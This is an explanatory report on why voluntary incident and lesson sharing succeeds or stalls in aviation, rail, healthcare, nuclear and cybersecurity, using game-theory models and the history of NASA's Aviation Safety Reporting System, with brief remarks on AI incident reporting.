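# Why voluntary sharing of incidents and lessons succeeds or stalls across industries, and what AI would need

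## What is a voluntary sharing scheme, and how can we tell whether it works?

A voluntary sharing scheme is a standing arrangement in which organisations or their staff report failures, threats or flaws so that others can learn from them, though no law requires it. Pilots tell NASA, the US space agency, about their own mistakes. Banks share details of attacks on their networks with one another, and nuclear plants send accounts of equipment failures to an industry-funded body. Some of these schemes have run for decades. Others started with much the same rules but lost their members or filled up with reports that nobody used.

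An *incident* is an event in which a system or process failed and caused harm or broke a rule or limit. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. A nurse who gives ten times the prescribed dose has had an incident even if the patient is unharmed, because the dose broke a limit. If the nurse notices the wrong dose at the bedside and sends it back, that is a near miss. The literature uses these words more loosely. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine safety-critical US industries (nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare) and counts near misses as incidents, as many safety scientists do.

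How a scheme defines an incident determines which events it collects. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use for AI. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" covers only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts "near harm". Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. In other fields, harmless events can make up most of the reports. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined 5.9 million reports from English hospitals, of which 70.3 percent described events that did the patient no harm and 0.9 percent described severe harm or death.

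The case for collecting near misses rests on the assumption that they have the same causes as the events that hurt people, and that only a last safeguard or luck prevented harm. This is plausible for dosing errors but less obviously true of rare disasters, which may arise from conditions that play no part in everyday slips.

### Design choices

Wei and Heim sort reporting systems along seven dimensions: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of event, how close the event came to harm, whether reporting is voluntary, who knows the reporter's name, and what the recipient does afterwards. The goal limits the choices on most of the others. A scheme can aim at learning or at accountability (holding someone responsible for the harm), but Wei and Heim found few that manage both, because firms do not volunteer their failures to the agency that fines them.

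Some schemes are therefore run by a *neutral operator*, a body with no power to punish those who report. The standard example is NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Pilots have less to fear from reporting to NASA because it does not regulate airlines. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want to solicit reports that make its own oversight look poor, and that an outside body has less reason to avoid them.

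In an open scheme, everyone who receives a report knows who sent it. In a confidential scheme, only a trusted party knows, usually the operator. In an anonymous scheme, only the reporter knows. Anonymity removes the most fear, but it means the operator can't ask the reporter follow-up questions. A common compromise is *de-identification*, in which the operator keeps the name long enough to ask questions, then removes the details that would reveal the person or the organisation.

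Schemes also differ in who may report. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, usually to an agency or professional body, from "citizen reporting" by journalists, watchdogs and the general public. Citizen reports don't need the cooperation of the organisation that failed, so they seldom include information that only that organisation has.

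### What gets shared

A *threat indicator* is a technical trace of an attack, such as the internet address an attacker used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. One computer can send thousands of these a day and another can block them automatically, so sharing takes little effort. But attackers change addresses quickly, so an indicator that arrives late is almost useless.

A software flaw lasts until someone repairs it, and a single report can help every user of the program. Attackers read the notices too, so a badly timed one can put users at risk. Testers can find a flaw before anything goes wrong, so Wei and Heim suggest that flaws in AI systems may need a different reporting channel from incidents.

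An account of error is one person's description of what went wrong on a particular day. It takes a few minutes to write, but the writer may lose a job or a licence over it, and an analyst has to read it before anyone else can use it. Organisational lessons take even more work to produce and use. Suppose a plant's maintenance backlog allowed three small faults to combine. Somebody has to investigate, managers have to agree to admit what was found, and readers elsewhere have to work out whether their own plants have the same weakness. Doing so may help them prevent a whole family of events rather than just one.

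The schemes in the table differ on all these points.

| Scheme | Start | Operator | Who reports | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (US aviation) | 1975 | NASA, for the FAA | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics | NASA removes names; the FAA, with exceptions, may not use reports to punish |
| Confidential Close Call Reporting System, C3RS (US rail) | 2007 | NASA, for the rail regulator | Staff of railroads that join | NASA removes names; limits on discipline |
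| National Reporting and Learning System (English health service) | 2003 | National Patient Safety Agency at first | Health service staff | De-identification of records |
| Patient Safety Organizations (US healthcare) | 2005 (the enabling law) | Private bodies on a federal list | Hospitals and clinicians | Privilege: a legal rule that keeps the reports out of court |
| Information sharing and analysis centers, ISACs (cybersecurity) | 1999 (first, in finance) | A member body in each sector | Member organisations | Limits on onward sharing; a 2015 US law against liability |
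| Automated Indicator Sharing (US cybersecurity) | 2016 | Department of Homeland Security | Companies and public agencies | The same 2015 law; anonymity by default |
| CVE records (public identifiers for software flaws) | 1999 | MITRE, a US non-profit | Software makers and researchers | None specific to the scheme |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (US) | 1979 | The institute, with money from plant owners | Nuclear plants | Confidentiality within the membership |
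| Responsible Care (chemicals) | 1985 (Canada) | Trade associations | Member companies | None in law |
| AI Incident Database | 2020 | A non-profit | Anyone | None; mostly published accounts |

Some of these are only loosely sharing schemes. Responsible Care is closer to a code of conduct than to a reporting channel. The AI Incident Database takes much of its material from news articles (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025), so its entries tend to be broad descriptions with little of the technical detail an investigator would want.

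The first two rows offer the most instructive comparison. Railways copied the aviation design, including the choice of NASA as operator. ASRS has received more than two million reports, but according to Wei and Heim, only 23 of some 800 US railroads had joined C3RS, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A neutral operator and a promise of confidentiality therefore cannot fully explain aviation's success.

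### Five steps from event to change

An event in one organisation improves another only if five things happen. Someone notices it and reports it; an analyst works out what it means; the operator sends the lesson back to the industry; and another organisation changes something as a result, which is *uptake*. Suppose that an industry has 1,000 events a year worth learning from, and (the rates are invented) that staff notice half of them, report 0.3 of what they notice, and so on:

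| Step | Rate | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | 0.5 | 500 |
| Reported | 0.3 | 150 |
| Analysed | 0.2 | 30 |
| Sent back | 0.5 | 15 |
| Adopted elsewhere | 0.4 | 6 |

Only six lessons are adopted per 1,000 events, even though none of the rates looks disastrous on its own. Because the rates multiply, doubling any one of them would double the result to twelve. But the noticing rate can at most double, while the analysis rate could rise fivefold.

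Now suppose that the analysts can read only 30 reports a year. If a campaign doubles the number of reports from 150 to 300, the analysed share drops from 0.2 to 0.1, and the scheme still produces six lessons. This assumes that the analysts read whatever comes up next. If they can quickly pick out the promising reports, having more reports gives them a better choice; otherwise, each good report is just less likely to be read. Many schemes put their effort into soliciting reports, but a scheme in this position would do better to spend the money on analysts.

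Rare hazards are the least likely to produce lessons that others adopt. At these rates, a single event has a 0.6 percent chance of leading to a change elsewhere. If events are independent, a hazard that causes 100 events a year has about a 45 percent chance of producing at least one adopted lesson, and one that causes ten has about a 6 percent chance. This is a reason to pool reports across organisations, since a hazard that is rare in one firm may be fairly common across an industry.

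Figures for the whole chain are scarce. The closest to a measurement is a survey in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents* (Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot, 2013), which asked 303 Dutch safety professionals how well their organisations carried out four stages of learning. The share who thought a stage went well fell from 65 percent for investigating incidents to 60 for planning a remedy, 51 for carrying it out and 38 for evaluating it. The researchers multiplied these shares and took the result, under 8 percent, as the share of learning potential that organisations use. That calculation is questionable because the figures are shares of respondents, not of incidents. If the same well-run firms do everything well, as many as 38 percent could be good at all four stages. The decline across the stages is more certain than the final number, and it describes learning inside one organisation,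 before any lesson is shared with others.

For HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, the inspector general of the US health department took harm that reviewers had already found among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and asked the hospitals what they had done about it. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports the results. Hospitals had recorded 94 of the 266 harm events. In nearly half of the missed cases, staff had not regarded the event as harm. The inspector general had enough information to follow up 48 of the recorded events. Of those 48, hospitals investigated 17 and made changes after 11. If the other recorded events went the same way, about 8 percent of the harm events led to any change in the hospital where they happened. Hospitals voluntarily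 sent seven of the 266 events, fewer than 3 percent, to outside groups for others to learn from.

### Why report counts mislead

The number of reports a scheme receives is a poor measure of whether it works, although operators like to announce it. It equals the number of events multiplied by the share that people report, and outsiders see only the product. If events fall from 1,000 to 900 while the share reported rises from 15 to 20 percent, reports rise from 150 to 180. A newspaper could present that rise as a safety crisis, even though harm has fallen and people have become more candid.

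The English hospital data show this on a large scale. Howell and colleagues counted 66,931 reports for 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 in a single year by 2013. The number rose because staff had started to use the system, not because hospitals had become so much more dangerous. Across hospitals in 2011, the reporting rate had practically no correlation with mortality (−0.01, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect correlation). Rates were higher at hospitals whose staff felt encouraged to report (0.26) and lower at those whose staff said the employer punished people (−0.18). These correlations are weak and cannot establish which way the influence runs, but they fit the view that the rate reflects willingness to report as much as danger. English regulators were using reporting rates to judge hospitals at the time. Howell and colleagues advise against this, and a hospital that expects a bad mark for reporting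 more also has a reason to report less.

A better measure is the capture rate, the share of independently counted events that reached the scheme. The inspector general calculated it from medical records, and it can be compared over time. An earlier HHS OIG estimate was 14 percent, against 35 percent (94 of 266) in the later sample, although the two studies were not identical. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of 91 percent for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States. That is probably close to the highest rate a scheme can reach, because bird strikes are hard to miss and don't embarrass anyone.

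The content of reports can be measured as well. Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues (2025) note in *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* that US hospitals typically receive thousands of reports a year, but only 32 to 65 percent contain usable insight into why the event happened, and the people who file them rarely hear back. The share of reporters who get an answer is easy to record, and it matters because people who never hear back have little reason to report again.

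The most direct measure of whether a scheme works is uptake, meaning how many other organisations changed something because of a shared lesson and whether the same failure then became rarer among them. Uptake is also the hardest measure to obtain, because de-identification makes lessons difficult to trace, members may claim changes they have not made, and severe failures are so rare that a decline can take years to become visible. For threat indicators, the more modest equivalent is how many arrived in time to block an attack. A scheme whose reports keep increasing while the same failure keeps appearing in them is good at collecting reports but achieves little else.

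Schemes are often thought to stall for four reasons. Free-riding is using what others share while sharing little or nothing, which leaves a few members to supply everyone. Participation decay is the loss of members or active contributors over time, which can lead to further losses as less material is shared. Fear of liability keeps organisations silent because a frank report may later be used in a lawsuit or an enforcement case. Gaming is reporting, withholding or labelling events to gain credit, protection or a better score, so reports continue but are uninformative.

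## Why would one organisation give its lessons to others?

Sharing a lesson takes some effort, but others can then reuse it with almost none. If a plant writes up how a valve failed, any number of readers can use the account without leaving less of it for the rest. Economists call such a good non-rival. It is a *public good* if its owner cannot keep anyone from using it, as with a notice on an open website, and a *club good* if the owner can exclude non-members, as with a bulletin that an ISAC sends only to its members.

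Shared lessons invite free-riding whether they are a public good or a club good. Anyone can use a public good without contributing to it. A club can charge a fee, but the fee pays for the operator's staff and doesn't produce any lessons. A bank that pays its dues but never reports the attacks it suffers is still free-riding. To stop that, the club has to make access depend on contributing lessons, so somebody has to find out what the bank kept to itself.

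### Ten firms with a lesson each

Suppose that each of ten firms learns one lesson a year. Sharing it costs the firm 3 in staff time, legal review and embarrassment, and each of the other nine gains 1. (The numbers are invented.) Sharing therefore creates 9 for the others, a net gain of 6 for the group, but the firm that shares loses 3. One firm's result for the year depends on what the others do:

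| | The other nine share | The other nine stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| The firm shares | 9 − 3 = 6 | −3 |
| The firm stays silent | 9 | 0 |

In both columns, the firm earns 3 more by staying silent. All ten firms face this same prisoner's dilemma, so they all stay silent and earn nothing, although each could have earned 6 if all had shared.

But firms in an industry deal with each other year after year, so they can make sharing conditional. Suppose all ten share, and sharing stops for good if a silent firm is discovered. The *discount factor*, δ, is the value of a gain next year relative to the same gain now. A firm that keeps sharing earns 6 a year, which is worth 6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ) in total. A silent firm that the others discover at once earns 9 this year and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good as staying silent if 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 1/3, so only a firm that valued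 next year's gains at less than a third of this year's would break the agreement.

Now suppose that the others discover a firm's silence only 10 percent of the time. A silent firm collects 9 this year and has a 90 percent chance of being able to do the same next year, so its expected total, V, equals 9 + 0.9δV, or 9/(1 − 0.9δ). Sharing is at least as good as silence if 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 9/(1 − 0.9δ). Multiplying out gives 6 − 5.4δ ≥ 9 − 9δ, so δ must be at least 3/3.6, or about 0.83. The same steps for any chance of discovery p give a threshold of 3/(3 + 6p). A discount factor of 0.83 corresponds to an interest rate of about 20 percent, meaning the firm treats 1.20 next year as equal to 1 today.

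| Chance of discovering silence each year | Lowest discount factor at which sharing is stable | Same threshold as a yearly interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.33 | 200% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.83 | 20% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 2% |

Most established firms can borrow at well under 20 percent, which implies a discount factor above 0.83. But the discount factor also includes the chance that the decision-maker will still be around to benefit. If a security manager has a one in five chance of changing jobs each year, that manager's discount factor cannot exceed 0.8, and the manager does better by staying silent. A 10 percent chance of discovery is also high for some events. Outsiders often learn of a breach that exposes customers' data, but a near miss may leave no trace outside the firm, so the model gives little reason to expect firms to share near misses out of self-interest.

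False alarms make sharing harder to sustain. Suppose the group also has a 1 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that a given honest firm has been silent. With a 10 percent chance of discovering real silence, the threshold rises to about 0.94, and ten honest firms would stop sharing after about ten years on average. Expelling only the suspect would do less damage, because the other nine would each still earn 8 − 3 = 5 a year. A club can expel a firm, but contributors to a public good can punish a silent firm only by withholding lessons from everybody.

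Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, analyse a game of this form for any number of firms. They assume that an observer catches a silent firm more than half the time and wrongly suspects an honest one less than half the time. Firms that are patient enough can then sustain nearly full sharing if either an outside body publishes its assessments or the firms tell one another their suspicions. They do not work out how the patience required depends on the accuracy of the monitoring. In their two-firm example, the punishments are milder than a permanent end to sharing. When the evidence points to one firm, that firm can expect to gain less in later rounds and its partner can expect to gain more.

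Repeated dealing makes sharing possible but not inevitable. If all ten firms are silent, none gains by being the first to share, so silence is stable too. Two industries with the same rules and costs could settle into opposite habits, depending on what members expected of each other at the start. This may be partly why adopting a successful scheme's rules does not reliably bring the same success.

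### Does sharing replace security spending or add to it?

Most of the formal work on sharing concerns computer security. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on protection. A firm's own spending and the work its partner shares both lower its chance of a breach, with diminishing returns. Gordon and colleagues assume that neither firm gains or loses when the other is breached, which rules out rivalry as a motive for not sharing.

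If something outside the firms enforces sharing, both are better off. In the simplest case, a partner's shared work substitutes directly for a firm's own. If each firm would spend 10 on security alone and each passes on half of what it does, each then spends 6.67 and is as safe as before. In other cases, security can improve or get slightly worse. In one example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent, but its total expected cost still falls.

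The result changes when the firms choose how much to share. In the same example, if the first firm stops sharing while the second continues, the second has to go back to spending 10. The first benefits from half of that and needs to spend only 5. Sharing costs nothing in this model, so the only reason to stop is that a partner who gets less help spends more. Gordon and colleagues conclude that no sharing is the only equilibrium (a situation in which neither firm gains by changing its choice alone). But a firm whose partner shares nothing is indifferent, because sharing neither costs it anything nor changes what it receives. The conclusion therefore needs at least a small cost of sharing, which real firms certainly have.

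The proposed remedy is to charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected under full sharing. Each firm would then care about the other's breaches as much as its own. To set the subsidy, however, the operator would have to know every firm's vulnerability and potential losses, which are among the things firms are least willing to reveal.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by including customers in their model. Two competitors choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, then set their prices. Customers prefer a safer firm, and trust it more if they know that its competitor shares lessons with it. But sharing risks leaks that drive customers away. As an example, they cite the security company NGSS, which broke with the reporting centre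 CERT in 2003, claiming that CERT had passed details of NGSS's discoveries to third parties.

Under these assumptions, both firms share some information, but never all of it. If one firm shares or spends more, its competitor's best response is to do more of both. This is partly because sharing makes the competitor's product more attractive, so the competitor can charge more, and the firm that shared can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. The effect matters most where products are similar and price competition is fierce, so the model implies that close competitors have the most to gain from sharing. Some of that gain comes from customers paying higher prices. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that society is better off with sharing, and that firms left to themselves share less than would be best for society. They want the law to stop firms from using sharing bodies to fix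 prices.

The result depends on several conditions. If sharing worries customers instead of reassuring them, neither firm shares anything. If one firm's security spending draws many customers away from the other, the two firms' efforts may stop reinforcing each other. Sharing is also less attractive when security costs grow with sales, as they can when a firm pays an outside contractor according to the firm's size. Shared lessons then lower the competitor's cost per unit, which lets it cut prices.

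The two papers disagree mainly about whether customers notice that a company shares. This is plausible for companies that sell security products to large corporations, whose buyers may ask about ISAC membership. Hospital patients and bank customers rarely know what their provider has told its peers, so the earlier, more pessimistic model probably fits them better. Neither paper tests its model on data. Laube and Böhme's 2017 review, *Strategic Aspects of Cyber Risk Information Sharing*, found that many theoretical papers assume sharing is beneficial and that empirical checks are often missing. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident and fewer than 10 percent said it notified an ISAC. This fits their prediction, but many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC.

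### What a firm can get back

In the ten-firm model, a firm gets nothing back from sharing its own lesson. In practice it may, and if that private return is worth more than 3, the firm will share even in a single round where no one sees whether it does. The return has to depend on sharing, because a benefit that also goes to members who don't share is a reason to join a scheme but not to contribute to it.

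| Private return | How it reaches the firm | Does a silent member get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | A regulator waives or reduces the penalty for an event that the firm or its employee reported | No |
| Help in a crisis | Members who know the firm lend it staff, equipment or analysis | Perhaps, but less readily |
| Reputation | Customers and partners trust a firm that takes part | Largely, because membership is easier to see than contributions |
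| Early warning | Other members recognise the event and send back what they know about it | General alerts, but no answers about its own event |
| Protection from a rival's accident | The lesson prevents an accident elsewhere that would have hurt the whole industry | Only the protection that other firms' lessons provide |

The last of these can be very large. Suppose that an accident at any plant would cost every firm in the industry 300, through closures, new rules and lost public support. If a lesson makes such an accident just one percentage point less likely, it is worth 3 to the firm that shares it, which covers the cost of sharing. Nuclear operators are close to this position, which helps to explain why they were willing to enforce sharing on one another. In other industries, firms gain business when a rival fails. When a retailer loses its customers' card details, some of them switch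 to its competitors, who then have a reason to keep their lessons to themselves. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this motive but leave it out of their model, so their prediction of no sharing does not depend on it.

Immunity from penalties is the easiest benefit to tie to a report, because the regulator can make reporting a condition of leniency. It is worth most to people and firms that have broken a rule. A company whose network was attacked by criminals may have broken no rule, in which case immunity gives it little reason to report.

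### Who contributes to threat-sharing communities

The best data on contributions come from MISP, open-source software that organisations use to exchange descriptions of cyberattacks. In *Efficient Collective Action for Tackling Time-Critical Cybersecurity Threats*, Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2022) examined the full history of one MISP community, run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. By February 2022 it had 1,908 member organisations and 39,639 threat events. Ten organisations had contributed 66.62 percent of the events, and the top two a third. Another 475 had contributed about 28 events each on average. The remaining 1,423, about 75 percent of the members, had contributed nothing to the wider community.

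Contributions did not simply follow size. One of the top ten contributors had one user on the platform and contributed 1,141 events, while another had 56 users and contributed 1,060. Gillard and colleagues fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.54 to the distribution. On that curve, organisations contributing at least ten times as much were only about three and a half times rarer, so a few members at the top supplied most of the total.

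The ten-firm model predicts that either everyone shares or nobody does, which does not match this community. The most likely explanation is that members differ. A national response centre has a public mandate to share, and a firm that already collects threat data for its own use can publish it at little extra cost. Such members may gain more from sharing than it costs them, and so share regardless of what others do. The remaining members face a situation closer to the original dilemma. Gillard and colleagues did not identify the organisations, so this explanation is untested.

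Some of the silent 75 percent may not be free-riding. Gillard and colleagues could not see what members shared privately in smaller groups, and a small organisation may seldom see an attack that others have not already described. Reading a lesson also doesn't use it up. In the ten-firm model, a lesson shared by only one firm still creates a net gain of 6. Free-riding does harm because the lessons that only silent members know go unshared, and because the scheme comes to depend on a few contributors. If the top ten organisations left this community, it would lose two-thirds of its flow of shared information. Automated sharing in the United States later suffered losses of this kind.

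Larger groups may suffer more from free-riding. Gillard and colleagues cite the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups provide collective goods more easily, and a study of peer-to-peer networks in which larger communities provided more in total but each member became less inclined to cooperate. In the ten-firm model, however, adding members makes sharing easier to sustain if each new member also gains 1 from every lesson, because an excluded firm loses more. With certain discovery, increasing the group from 10 firms to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.33 to 0.03. So if large groups do worse, it must be for other reasons, such as silence being harder to spot or lessons overlapping.

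Gillard and colleagues also found a possible benefit to contributors. A 10 percent rise in the number of organisations in the community was associated with members finishing their description of an attack in about 3 percent less time. Organisations that had completed more events were also faster. Neither finding shows cause. Membership grew almost linearly, so its effect is hard to separate from the passage of time. Completion time was also measured from an event's creation to its last edit, so recent events could look faster than they were because they had had less time to collect late edits.

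The information members share also fits the theory's prediction that they will favour whatever is easy to give. For *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) collected about 6 million items from ten public sources between 2014 and 2023. Malware signatures and web addresses, which software can produce automatically, made up more than 90 percent. Only 0.09 percent of the indicators came with a rule that a defender could use to detect the attack. Jin and colleagues cite a survey in which many organisations said that they valued knowledge of attackers' methods more than simple indicators, so the information they value more is also scarcer. Some of this imbalance may arise because one attacker using one method can generate thousands of addresses.

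Firms that sell security have a further reason to hold back, because their information is their product. Jesus, Bains and Chang, in *Sharing Is Caring*, note that threat feeds come almost entirely from specialised businesses, which have a commercial interest in not publishing quickly enough to stop an attack. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced samples through this market by submitting program files containing unique network addresses and watching where those addresses turned up. When vendors passed the information on, disruption of the threat almost always followed, but some vendors shared selectively, which made the whole system less useful. Sharing in this field therefore does produce the gain to others described in the ten-firm model, but some of the firms best placed to provide that gain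 withhold part of it.

### People who report without being paid for it

All of these models treat an organisation as a single decision-maker that cares only about its own gains. Gordon and colleagues set aside informal sharing between individuals, which they call "unpredictable and ephemeral". Yet some of the largest schemes, including NASA's for aviation, rely on reports from individuals, and each report mostly benefits strangers.

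People also volunteer to share information in cybersecurity. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, whose more than 4,000 members came together during the pandemic to share threat information freely. If people acted only out of self-interest, we would not expect a community of that size. However, the coalition mostly gathered information that industry sources already had. Goodwill attracted members, but many had no private data to contribute because it belonged to their employers.

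An organisation and its staff can also want different things. An engineer may be eager to warn a colleague at another company, while the company's lawyers see only the risk of a lawsuit. The hospitals that the US inspector general studied had recorded many more harm events than they shared with outside groups. Staff may have recorded events because their employer required it, so the gap does not show how strongly they felt a duty to share, but it does show how much information can stay inside an organisation.

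The ten-firm model can allow for duty by assuming that a person values a stranger's gain at some fraction of their own. If sharing a lesson brings others a gain of 9 and the sharer a loss of 3, it is worth sharing when that fraction is at least a third, which is a lot to ask. If a promise of immunity and a short form reduce the loss to 0.5, a fraction of about one-eighteenth is enough. On this account, protection can work without rewarding people for reporting, as long as it reduces their loss enough for an ordinary sense of professional duty to outweigh it.

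## Why do pilots keep reporting their own mistakes?

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) exists because one airline knew of a danger that another airline's crew did not. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. Its crew misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and barely missed the mountain. NASA's essay *ASRS* explains that the crew told United, which warned its own pilots but had no channel for warning those at other airlines. Linda Connell, who later directed ASRS, says in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association article *Secret is safe* that United did tell the FAA, but the regulator didn't know what to do with the information.

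The FAA started a voluntary programme in 1975 and offered to waive penalties for people who reported. Connell recalls that it had received no reports after six months, but Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over, which implies that there had been a few. Pilots had reason not to report. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA had collected reports of near misses between aircraft under a promise of immunity, then withdrawn the promise after about a year. Reports dried up and the FAA abandoned the scheme. Pilots' groups also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they supplied for a study of near collisions.

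The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive the reports, so the FAA turned to NASA, which studied human error in flight and had no power to fine or ground anyone. The main pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the scheme after winning changes such as the removal of airline names from the database. NASA began taking reports on 15 April 1976. The designers had expected about 2,000 a year and got more than 5,000.

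This is the closest aviation has come to an experiment on the neutral operator. The FAA had also offered a waiver of penalties in 1975, so the waiver cannot explain the jump in reports. But the organisations' endorsement came at the same time as NASA's involvement, and NASA's name might have achieved much less without it.

### The path of one report

Suppose a captain mishears an altitude, climbs 400 feet too high and corrects the error before coming near another aircraft. The captain spends about 30 minutes filling in a form to explain what happened and why. The top of the form, called the identification strip, has the captain's name and contact details.

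NASA date-stamps the report and checks whether it describes a crime or an accident, neither of which it can keep confidential. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. The FAA also receives both kinds of report, with the name attached. The captain's error is not an accident under the legal definition, which covers events such as deaths, serious injuries and substantial damage.

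Two analysts then read the report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If a detail is missing, one of them may call the captain. In 1979, analysts wanted to call about 16 percent of the people who filed reports and reached about 70 percent of those.

An analyst removes the names, the airline and anything else that could reveal who was involved. NASA sends the identification strip back to the captain, keeps no copy and destroys the original report. The captain then holds the only proof of having filed it, and NASA has no record identifying the captain that it could be made to hand over. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

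If a report reveals a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. In the late 1970s, a controller cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800. NASA had already received a similar report, so it could see a pattern when he reported this, and it told the FAA, which changed the procedure. In 2023, an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles led the airport to repaint and enlarge an "X" on its pavement. NASA cannot order such changes, and recipients can ignore its alerts.

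The rest of the material goes into a newsletter, research studies and a public database. NASA roughly classifies every report, but only about 7 percent reach the database. Reporters also get feedback. While he was director of ASRS, Reynard wrote in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that each reporter got back the strip, a letter of thanks, the latest newsletter and two blank forms. He thought that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results.

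NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, up from 90,100 in 2014, with a low of 65,656 in the pandemic year of 2020. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives a total of more than 2.3 million reports, with over 10,000 usually arriving each month. Most no longer come straight from individuals. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, NASA expected 126,000 aviation reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 from their internal systems and individuals sending 18,660 online and 240 on paper. Part of the growth therefore comes from software that lets a pilot write one report for both the airline and NASA.

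Analysis has not kept pace with the number of reports. The programme costs about $3 million a year, or $24 a report, and Connell told the Flight Safety Foundation that flat funding limited how many reports her staff could select for public use. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* records that the scheme issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports in its first quarter, or one for every 11. From 2014 to 2023, it issued 1,556 alerts from about 928,000 reports, or one for every 600. Many of the later reports probably describe small errors that the airline had already dealt with, so the fall in the alert rate overstates the loss. Even so, ASRS seems to need more analysts rather than more reports.

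### What the waiver covers

By leaving the assigned altitude, the captain also broke a rule, and the FAA may hear about it from the controller. NASA's confidentiality doesn't help with that, because the FAA has its own evidence. This is where the waiver matters. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator will impose no fine and no licence suspension if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
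- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacks the competence or qualifications for the licence;
- no FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law in the five years before the event; and
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still put the violation on record, so a pilot who relies on the waiver usually can't use it again for five years, though anyone may file as many reports as they like. According to the law firm Shackelford, the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, refused the waiver in one case because the person's conduct, though not deliberate, was not "inadvertent" either.

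The FAA also promises not to seek the reports or use them in enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. Reynard thought this promise was essential, but he could imagine a scheme succeeding without the waiver.

The waiver used to be much broader. In 1976, a single timely report protected everyone involved in an event, and the FAA closed its investigation as soon as it learned that someone had reported. In 1979, FAA head Langhorne Bond tried to abolish the waiver and keep only confidentiality. He told Congress that in 1976 and 1977 the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and lost 116 to the waiver. He also said one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28 percent of the lost cases had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether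 a report existed, and another 40 percent because of other FAA shortcomings.

Under pressure, Bond accepted a compromise, which took effect in July 1979. The waiver now protected only the person who filed, they had to prove they had filed, and a violation could stay on record. Reynard believed the broader version would eventually have provoked the FAA into ending both the waiver and the scheme.

### Do people report mainly to escape punishment?

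Bond's complaint about the blank forms is still the main objection to ASRS. If pilots file to protect themselves, their reports might not contain useful lessons.

Connell says that about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so the waiver could be a motive for up to 58 percent. A much smaller share concerns cases that the FAA was pursuing. When ASRS managers checked a sample of about 3,300 FAA enquiries in 1978, only 175 matched a report, and another estimate put reports on enforcement matters at about 3 percent. These figures are compatible because a pilot who breaks a rule rarely knows whether anyone noticed, and a report that takes half an hour to write can protect them if someone did. Many people probably report as a precaution, and very few ever use the waiver.

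The 1979 change is a partial test of whether immunity is the main reason pilots report. It narrowed the waiver, yet reports rose from some 5,000 a year to an average of about 15,000, and ASRS had received more than 297,000 by the mid-1990s. Air traffic and awareness of the scheme also grew in those years, and the new rule may have added reports by making each crew member file separately, but it clearly did not drive reporters away. The abandoned near-miss scheme shows the effect of removing immunity altogether, but there the regulator also received the reports. Nobody has tried removing the waiver while keeping NASA, which is what Bond proposed.

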